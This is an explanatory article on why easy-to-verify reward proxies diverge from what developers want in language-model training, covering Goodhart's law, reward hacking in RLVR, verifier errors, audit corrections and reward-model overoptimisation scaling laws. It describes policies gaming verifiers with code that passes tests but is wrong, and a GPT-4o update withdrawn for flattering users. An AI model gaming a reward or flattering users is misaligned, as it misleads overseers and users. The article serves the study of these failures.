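# How reward proxies that are easy to verify diverge from unmeasured targets in language model training

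## What training rewards and what developers want

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers turn this network into an assistant by training it in stages, the later of which train it to raise a score. The score has to be easy to compute because it may need to be computed millions of times in a training run. Developers want something broader, such as code that a colleague can maintain or an explanation that leaves a reader better informed. Nobody can check for these qualities millions of times, and for some of them there is no agreed way to check at all.

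The *target* is what the developers want the model to do well, whether or not anyone measures it. The *proxy* is the score that training or evaluation uses in place of the target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the target. The order matters more than the numbers. A teacher who marks every essay ten points too low still ranks the class correctly, unlike one who marks by length.

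### One prompt through four stages

Suppose a user types "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The model's response depends on how far its training has progressed.

Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, and each step adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody grades the network's output. A model fresh from this stage continues the request as a document might. It may produce a function or three more exercises, because sentences like the request often appear in lists of homework problems. Most of the finished model's knowledge of Python and medians comes from this stage.

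Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token method on a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers. For the median request, the answer might be a six-line function and a sentence of explanation. After this training, the model answers the request instead of continuing the worksheet. But the training examples contain only good answers, so they give the model no information about where its own attempts fall short.

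Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from those attempts. Developers sample two responses to the request and a person picks the better one. A *reward model*, usually another neural network, learns from many such choices to predict which response people would prefer. It gives each response a score r, and in the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores translate into a probability:

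P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. The language model then trains to earn high predicted scores. In this role it goes by the name *policy*, which means the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. As Wang and colleagues set out, the policy maximises

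average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the response and β a number that the developers choose. The second term is the *KL distance*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one takes the policy's own responses, asks how many times likelier each has become since the start, and averages the natural logarithms of those ratios. If every response that the policy still gives has become exactly twice as likely, the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A larger β makes movement dearer.

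Some developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert compares three open models' answers to 16 prompts before and after this step. The earlier answers tend to be unbroken prose. The later ones keep the same facts but start with a definition and organise the rest under headers and in numbered lists. For the request for a median function, one would expect tidier code, with comments and a worked example. A person comparing two answers quickly will notice the tidier presentation well before noticing that one function fails on lists of even length. Lambert reports that preference training also improved performance in mathematics and coding in one open recipe, Tülu 3.

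The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the predicted preference with a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. Here the verifier would be a test suite that runs the function on inputs such as 3, 1, 2 and checks whether it returns 2. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts and four pass. If passing attempts score 1 and failing ones score 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, training makes each passing attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which it exceeds the average, and each failing attempt less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which it falls short. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that RLVR became the new major stage of training in 2025 and that models trained with it learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how (quoted in Willison,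 2025).

A verifier can reward an incorrect response if its checks miss the error. For example, a function meant to find the median might sort the list and return the middle item, or the higher of the two middle items if the length is even. For 3, 1, 2 it correctly returns 2, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 when the median is 2.5. If every test uses a list of odd length, this function earns the same full reward as a correct one. It is then an *accepted error*, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task.

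Many requests have no test suite or answer key. RAND describes the bottleneck for such open-ended work as a choice between naïve automatic metrics and costly human grading. An *LLM judge*, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's response, offers an alternative to both and can also supply a training reward. But Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and language preferences.

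### Ease of verification is a matter of degree

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* divides verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check can rank many solutions by quality. People often sort tasks into verifiable and unverifiable ones, but a task may have some of these properties and lack others, as a rough placement of four familiar tasks shows.

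| Task | Cost of a check | Speed | Agreement between checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | Almost nothing, given a stored answer | Under a second | Complete |
| A code patch | Tests cost effort to write once and little to rerun; a maintainer's review costs skilled time on every patch | Seconds or minutes for tests, longer for review | Complete on whether the tests pass, less so on whether the patch is good |
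| An essay | A knowledgeable reader each time | Minutes to read, perhaps hours to check the facts | Fair on facts, weaker on argument and style |
| A joke | A moment of one reader's attention | Seconds | Often poor |

The sum ranks first on every measure. When the tasks are ranked by how much judges agree, the patch comes second, the essay third and the joke last. When they are ranked by how quickly they can be checked, the joke moves up to second and the essay drops to last. Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. A reader can judge a joke immediately, but the next reader may judge it differently, and no further work will settle who was right. Developers can average the ratings of a thousand readers and train on the result, but they are then choosing whose amusement counts.

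Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as computing it, unless someone already has the answer. Tests written in advance make code easy to check in the same way, but they check something slightly different from what developers want. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. Its *Research Update* (2025) found that the agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The common remark that "coding is verifiable" therefore needs qualifying, because it is very easy to verify that a patch passes its tests but a good deal harder to verify that the project wants it.

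### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in an economy) that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the relation for the bank's chosen aggregate had broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers lean on it to steer the economy. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), his own account on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

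The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities. Hood and Piotrowska record in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. His wording in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) is slightly different: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In both sentences, "target" means the number that people aim at, which is the proxy rather than the target as defined above.

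Hood and Piotrowska retell a famous, perhaps apocryphal, Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual quota, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The managers in the cartoon know what they are doing, but a policy can exploit its reward without knowing it, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well. Goodhart's remark is weaker than people often assume. It concerns the relation between two quantities, and that relation can weaken while the thing people care about keeps improving, but more slowly than the score. Later writers have split Goodhart's law into several mechanisms and proved formal results about some of them.

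Two terms describe how far the proxy has diverged from the target. *Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after a higher proxy score has stopped improving performance on the target. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy score while performance on the target falls. Both differ from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. Lambert points out that in overoptimisation the policy improves on the proxy even on new examples. Checking the proxy score on held-out examples, the usual way to detect overfitting, will therefore not reveal overoptimisation.

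### A reward is not a benchmark

Developers use proxies as rewards to change a model during training. After training, they use proxies as benchmarks to score the model without changing it. People probably confuse the two uses because the same test suite can serve as either.

SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a benchmark that gives models real issues from open-source projects and grades their patches by running tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those grades with maintainers' decisions on whether to merge the patches, and finds that maintainers would reject many patches that pass. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on capability. The result also does not show that training on tests caused the gap. The benchmark's tests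 may be too loose to catch problems in any patch, whether a human or a model wrote it. The model may also have had no training on what maintainers like, or may have had that training and been unable to use it.

To attribute a gap between the proxy and the target to training, researchers have to score the same model at several points in a run, both on the proxy and on a separate measure that is closer to the target and played no part in the reward. If the proxy score rises while the other score stalls or drops, the reward is a plausible cause. A comparison run with a different reward would strengthen the case.

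Benchmarks can also miss a problem that training has caused. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it would endorse nearly anything a user told it. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards. The offline benchmark results looked good. Expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery.

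### Two explanations for a lag

Models have improved much faster at some tasks than at others. One explanation is that they lag where the *training signal*, the information training gives a model about good and bad responses, is scarce or misleading. Karpathy argued this in a November 2025 note, which Willison (2025) excerpts and MarketNews reprints at more length. He said that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. In his view, ability at other tasks has to come from imitation or lucky generalisation, so creative and strategic work falls behind.

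Wei states the same idea as a law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with, so his evidence doesn't show that models would have failed them.

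The rival explanation is that models lag on tasks that exceed their *capacity*, meaning what a model of a given size, architecture and pretraining could do under the best available training signal. Wei's law is compatible with this explanation, since the law predicts success only on tasks that are "possible to solve".

The two explanations predict different results. One test is to keep the model fixed and improve the signal, either by using more careful judges or by adding a verifier where none existed. If the lag shrinks, the signal was the cause. If the lag stays the same even with a signal that experts agree is good, the result favours the capacity explanation. Another test is to keep the signal fixed and enlarge the model. The capacity explanation predicts progress, while the signal explanation predicts that a larger model will optimize the same poor reward, possibly with more success.

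Two other effects can make the result harder to interpret. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training. If a better prompt closes a gap, the model already had the ability, and the result shows little about what heavier training would add. *Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks how much gains in automatically graded areas will carry over to other areas. If they carry over freely, a task may not need a good training signal of its own.

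The explanations also depend on each other. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests successive generations of models on one programming task with 14 requirements. Models before GPT-4o failed so badly that a verifier would have scored their attempts almost the same. Later models partly succeeded, and the same requirements then separated their stronger attempts from their weaker ones. In RLVR, if all 16 attempts score zero, each score equals the average and the policy learns nothing, so a weak model can make a good verifier look like a poor signal. Model size, data and rewards also usually all change between generations, so a better score from one generation to the next cannot by itself favour either explanation.

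## Why optimising a proxy can lower the target

Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control, but he did not explain why. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the explanations into four types, and later papers often use their names for these types.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because the proxy and the target correlate imperfectly, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects on the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. For example, raters may prefer a full page to a single line, but this is weak evidence that they would prefer forty pages.

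*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the target move together although neither causes the other. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent games the proxy, a definition that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) takes from Manheim and Garrabrant. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to do this, and the paper advises caution in extrapolating its results to models that could.

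One case can fall under several of these headings. Predicting whether the target will fall or merely rise more slowly than the proxy requires a model of how the error arises, which the headings don't provide.

### Selecting errors along with quality

The simplest model, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses, is

proxy = target + error.

Suppose the target and the error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average scores of the response kept are as follows.

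| Responses sampled | Proxy score of the winner | Target value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The winner's target value is half its proxy score because the target and the error contribute equally to the variation in scores. If the error had three times the target's standard deviation, the target would make up only a tenth of the score, and the best of 100 responses would score 7.9 on the proxy and 0.8 on the target. The proxy overstates the gain in both cases, but more selection still improves the target, so *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak Goodhart effect for normal errors. A developer who knows the two variances can also discount the scores to correct for the overstatement, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat.

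Normally distributed errors do less harm because extreme values are so rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring response in a large sample probably has a very large error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing a higher-scoring response from that group tends to mean choosing a worse one.

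RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which should discourage the policy from favouring responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty cannot guarantee this if the errors are heavy-tailed. In a numerical version of their construction, the starting model produces a response with an error above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one response in a billion. If a new policy gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by at least 10 points, but its KL distance from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and a frequency of one in 100,000, the gain is still at least 10 points and the distance drops to about 0.0003 nats.

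Continuing in this way produces policies with arbitrarily high proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL distances from the starting model. If the target has light tails, a policy that close to the starting model cannot be noticeably better on the target. This does not work if the errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t, each of the two policies just described would be about 10 nats from the starting model.

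The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL distance would both grow, and perhaps the target too. Heavy tails also require scores with no practical upper limit. A verifier that awards only 0 or 1 therefore can't produce them. Developers can clip other rewards, although clipping a trading agent's profits would remove its incentive to avoid very large losses.

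The evidence that Kwa and colleagues collected mostly suggests that real reward models don't have heavy-tailed errors. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for strings of random tokens were more ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found little. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A stronger search might find strings with higher scores, since nobody can score every string.

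If the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper bound, then the target provably rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. Without independence, this can fail. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the target is standard normal and the reward model is noisy only for responses with target values between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every target value, so the reward model is unbiased. But nearly all very high scores come from these middling responses when they have large positive errors, and selecting ever higher scores cannot push the expected target past 1.

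Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why experiments have measured overoptimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a way to grade Goodhart effects by strength without assuming independence.

### Qualities that the proxy leaves out

The errors discussed so far have been noise, but a proxy may also measure some qualities perfectly and ignore others that matter just as much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would cover every circumstance and so align the employee's incentives perfectly with the employer's. Real contracts have gaps, and the paper treats gaps in reward functions as equally unavoidable.

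The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this gap between proxy and target in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay only for measured results. This pay can raise or lower effort on the unmeasured tasks, depending on whether effort on one task makes effort on another easier or harder.

Consider a teacher who, without any bonus, spends five hours a week on exam exercises and five on open discussion. Call the hours a and b, and let the personal cost of departing from this routine be

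½(a − 5)² + ½(b − 5)² + k(a − 5)(b − 5).

The school introduces a bonus worth 3 for each hour of exam exercises. If k = 0.5, the two tasks compete because extra hours on exercises make discussion more tiring, and the teacher does best with nine hours of exercises and three of discussion. If k = −0.5, preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, and the teacher does best with nine hours of exercises and seven of discussion. In this case, a bonus for one task increases the hours spent on both.

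The bonus may be worthwhile even when the tasks compete. The teacher gives up two hours of discussion for four more hours of exercises, so the pupils lose only if an hour of discussion is worth more than twice an hour of exercises. In that case, the model implies that the school should pay no bonus, even though it can measure the exercises. The argument assumes that the teacher does some unmeasured work without being paid for it, since otherwise a bonus would have nothing to displace.

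A language model does not get tired, so the analogy needs something else for the tasks to compete over. This could be the length of a response or the model's weights. The model uses the same weights for everything, so an update that raises one quality may raise or lower others. For the median function from the previous section, training on tests probably also improves behaviour on many untested lists. It is much less clear whether it makes the code more readable, since a policy might also pass more tests by adding many special cases.

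*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of the competitive case. A resource limit forces trade-offs between several attributes that people value, and an AI system optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. In the paper's example, a content recommender affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

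Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimisation raises revenue and engagement, the two measured attributes, together. The total improves at first because these two were so low, and it reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so optimisation continues until the measured attributes are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1. The total is also 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

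Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The measured gains might still outweigh these losses. However, they also prove that the target can fall by any amount if an omitted attribute has enough room to fall. This second result holds if and only if, for any level of the target, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving any attribute far enough in either direction must eventually lower the target.

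The condition fails when gains in one attribute can always make up for losses in another. For example, if two attributes share a budget of 10 and the target is their sum, a system that optimises one can lower the other indefinitely while the total stays at 10. The assumption that, at the resource limit, more of one attribute always means less of another is harder to defend for language models, because it excludes cases where tasks help each other. The proxy also stays fixed throughout. If designers can revise it at intervals as the allocation of resources changes, the system can, in theory, produce value for them.

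### Accepted errors

A proxy that leaves out some qualities gives the same score to responses that differ only in those qualities. Wang and colleagues call this compression and point out that a flawed proxy may score a valid proof and a fabricated argument alike. A verifier compresses more than most proxies because every response it accepts earns the same reward.

Skalse and co-authors (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if one policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. The test suite that uses only lists of odd length is hackable. One policy might write a correct median function 90% of the time and otherwise fail the tests. Another might always write a function that handles odd lists correctly but returns the higher of the two middle items for even lists. The second policy would pass the tests every time but never write a correct function. Hackability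 requires only that such a pair exists, and training might never lead from one policy to the other.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when optimising a proxy lowers the target. They hold the verifier fixed and assume that it accepts every correct response. *Acceptance*, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the *hacked share*, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are incorrect. Correctness, the probability that a response is correct, is therefore p(1 − q).

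Suppose that during training p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward has gone up by more than half, while correctness has fallen from 0.45 to 0.40. If both numbers rise at a steady rate, correctness first climbs to 0.46 and turns down when p passes 0.59, and the reward gives no hint of the turn. A growing hacked share does not always do this much damage. Had q reached only 0.3, correctness would have risen to 0.56. Correctness falls at any moment when

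p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses.

What makes q grow? Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth movement of the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For each group of responses (correct, accepted errors and rejected) there is also a direction, s, that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. They show that the hacked share grows exactly when

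(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0.

They call the term with q *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more each update reinforces them. The other term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when moving from rejected towards correct responses also favours accepted errors over correct responses. In the median example, learning to sort the list and take the middle item moves the policy away from rejected code, but the careless function consists of exactly those steps. When leakage is negative, it counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

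In the simplest case, the policy has one response of each kind and one adjustable weight for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if accepted errors already outnumber correct responses. Moya and colleagues also simulated a policy that chooses among 48 responses to each of eight prompts, with acceptance starting at two-thirds, leakage at −1 and hack bias at 4q. When q started at 0.1, the sum of leakage and hack bias started at −0.6, and correctness rose with the reward. When q started at 0.3, the sum started at 0.2, and correctness rose and then fell. When q started at 0.5, the sum started at 1, and correctness fell from the beginning. Changing only the rejected responses, which changed the leakage, could also make the decline start earlier or prevent it.

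This analysis describes only the current point in training, because the directions change as the weights change. The equations also assume exact, continuous updates, though small discrete updates stayed close to the equations' predictions in the simulations.

#### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even complete training logs are not enough to detect the problem. Two runs could have the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices, even though every response the verifier accepts is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. At every step, the policy samples the same response in both runs, the verifier returns the same reward, and the weights change in the same way, so the logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise the alarm in both runs or in neither.

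Knowing that a verifier accepts some incorrect responses is not enough to identify them, because different ways of labelling the accepted responses as correct or incorrect can produce the same record. Two such labellings may disagree about every accepted response, in which case an adjustment that reduces errors under one reduces correct responses under the other. This also applies to KL penalties and other regularisers that use only the policy and the verifier.

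The proof covers only methods with no other source of information. Other information can still reveal accepted errors. For example, someone who reads the code and knows what a median is can rule out many labellings at once, and so can someone with a separate test suite.

#### Adding audits

Auditing some of the accepted responses shows which of them are correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to push the policy away from the errors found. This *raw* correction can also lower acceptance, because errors and correct responses depend on the same weights. Their *projected* correction removes the part of the push that would change acceptance, to a first approximation. Since acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, any reduction in errors from the correction is then matched by an equal gain in correct responses. The formal guarantee requires that the audits cover every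 error the policy might produce and that the correction stay strong enough throughout.

They tested both corrections on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model trained for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The results below are averages over five runs on test prompts.

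| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction, every accepted response audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

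A developer who tracked only acceptance could hardly tell the failed run from the successful ones. The raw correction finished slightly ahead of the projected one in each comparison, but the projected one improved faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected correction had reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts, against 65.6% for the raw one. With a quarter of the accepted responses audited, it needed about 72 audits per run. These results are encouraging for a remedy that needs so few audits, but the task was built around a shortcut the model had already learned to take. The audits were also never wrong, whereas audits of real software would cost more and find fewer errors.

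The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response also matters. Suppose accepted correct responses rise from 40% to 50% of the total, while correct responses that the verifier wrongly rejects fall from 20% to 5%. Overall correctness drops from 60% to 55%, even if accepted errors become rarer. The growth condition for q still holds among accepted responses, and so do the limits on what can be learned from the record, but the guarantee for the audit correction does not. The equations also assume a fixed verifier, so they don't cover cases where developers notice the problem with even lists and change the rewards by adding a test for them halfway through training.

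### Planning for a set of plausible rewards

Developers who cannot identify the true reward may still be able to estimate how far the proxy could be from it. Laidlaw and co-authors measure this gap by the correlation r between the two rewards on a reference policy's behaviour, where the reference policy might be the starting model. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

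Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They solve for this worst reward exactly, which yields a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in the true reward:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the gain in the proxy over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 5, the lower bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

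Chi-squared increases much more than KL distance when a policy adopts behaviour that was very rare. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL distance of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared of about 100,000. The guarantee holds only for policies that do only what the reference policy sometimes does, and only if the assumed correlation is right, which developers cannot check without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards in five test environments than the earlier method of Laidlaw and co-authors, which penalises chi-squared but relies on a single proxy.

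Checking an LLM judge against human labels can also miss errors on rare behaviour. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that is wrong only about a few bad outputs. Suppose the starting model produces these outputs once in 1,000 responses, and the judge scores them one point above good ones when they should score one point below. The judge's average squared error on samples from the starting model is only 0.004. But training against this judge with a KL weight β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, so the optimal policy produces one about 96% of the time.

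Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, *envelope sampling*, chooses which outputs experts should label by considering every reward within a chosen distance of the judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these rewards would give that output, then samples outputs in proportion to those probabilities. Experts then see the outputs that training might make common, and developers correct the judge before using it. In their stylised model, the number of labels needed grows as bad outputs become rarer with ordinary samples, but not with envelope samples. The true reward has to lie within the chosen distance, which they acknowledge developers typically cannot verify. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, reward hacking remained after the judge was corrected with ordinary samples but decreased when envelope samples were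 used.

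## A reward model trained to imitate a fixed judge

Measuring the target at many points in a training run is expensive when people supply the scores, since each point may need many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the *gold* model. They defined its score as the target, so they could compute the target for any response at any stage. The paper reported the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in language models, and several later experiments copy its design.

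### Gold labels and smaller proxies

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and in each pair the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices.

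They then optimised against each proxy using either reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling is the kind of selection described in the previous section. It keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and doesn't change the policy's weights. The gold model scored the results of both methods but did not affect the optimisation. Gold scores were in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average at zero.

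One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single sample, the policy produced a rambling answer about mussels. The winner among ten samples was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on a small proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The winner among 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many prompts.

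### The fitted curves

To compare amounts of optimisation, one needs the KL distance. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a fresh sample has a lower proxy score than a given response. The response is selected if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). It could be any of the n samples, so best-of-n sampling makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as an upper bound. For example, if a policy always wrote the same answer, the KL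 distance would be zero for any n.

With d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that these laws fit the gold scores:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early rise and β the later decline.

The square root fits because, with a perfect proxy, the gold score would rise in nearly a straight line with d, with no β term to lower it. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the best of 10, 100 and 10,000 responses would average 1.54, 2.51 and 3.85, which are 1.30, 1.32 and 1.34 times d.

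For an imperfect proxy, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n law.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Responses sampled | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Sampling 22,000 responses takes about 150 times the work needed to reach the peak, and yields a gold score no higher than sampling six. With 24 million, the selected response is on average no better than a single response from the policy. The decline can't be detected from the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d in the experiments.

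The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the d of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. Its formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n law on data up to n = 1,000, then tests it up to n = 60,000, a KL distance of about 10 nats, where it predicted the gold scores well. This is better evidence than a good fit to data the researchers already had. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated from small KL distances to larger ones, but the researchers had seen the results at larger distances before choosing that law.

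The gold score rose and fell over a much larger KL distance in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

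If the proxy's errors were normally distributed, selecting on them would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised responses look less and less like those the proxy was trained on. This is plausible, but the curves alone can't establish the cause.

### Reward-model size and policy size

The experiment has two model sizes in it. A larger reward model improves the training signal, whereas a larger policy has more capacity.

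Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, so the gain from a larger proxy came from a weaker decline in the gold score.

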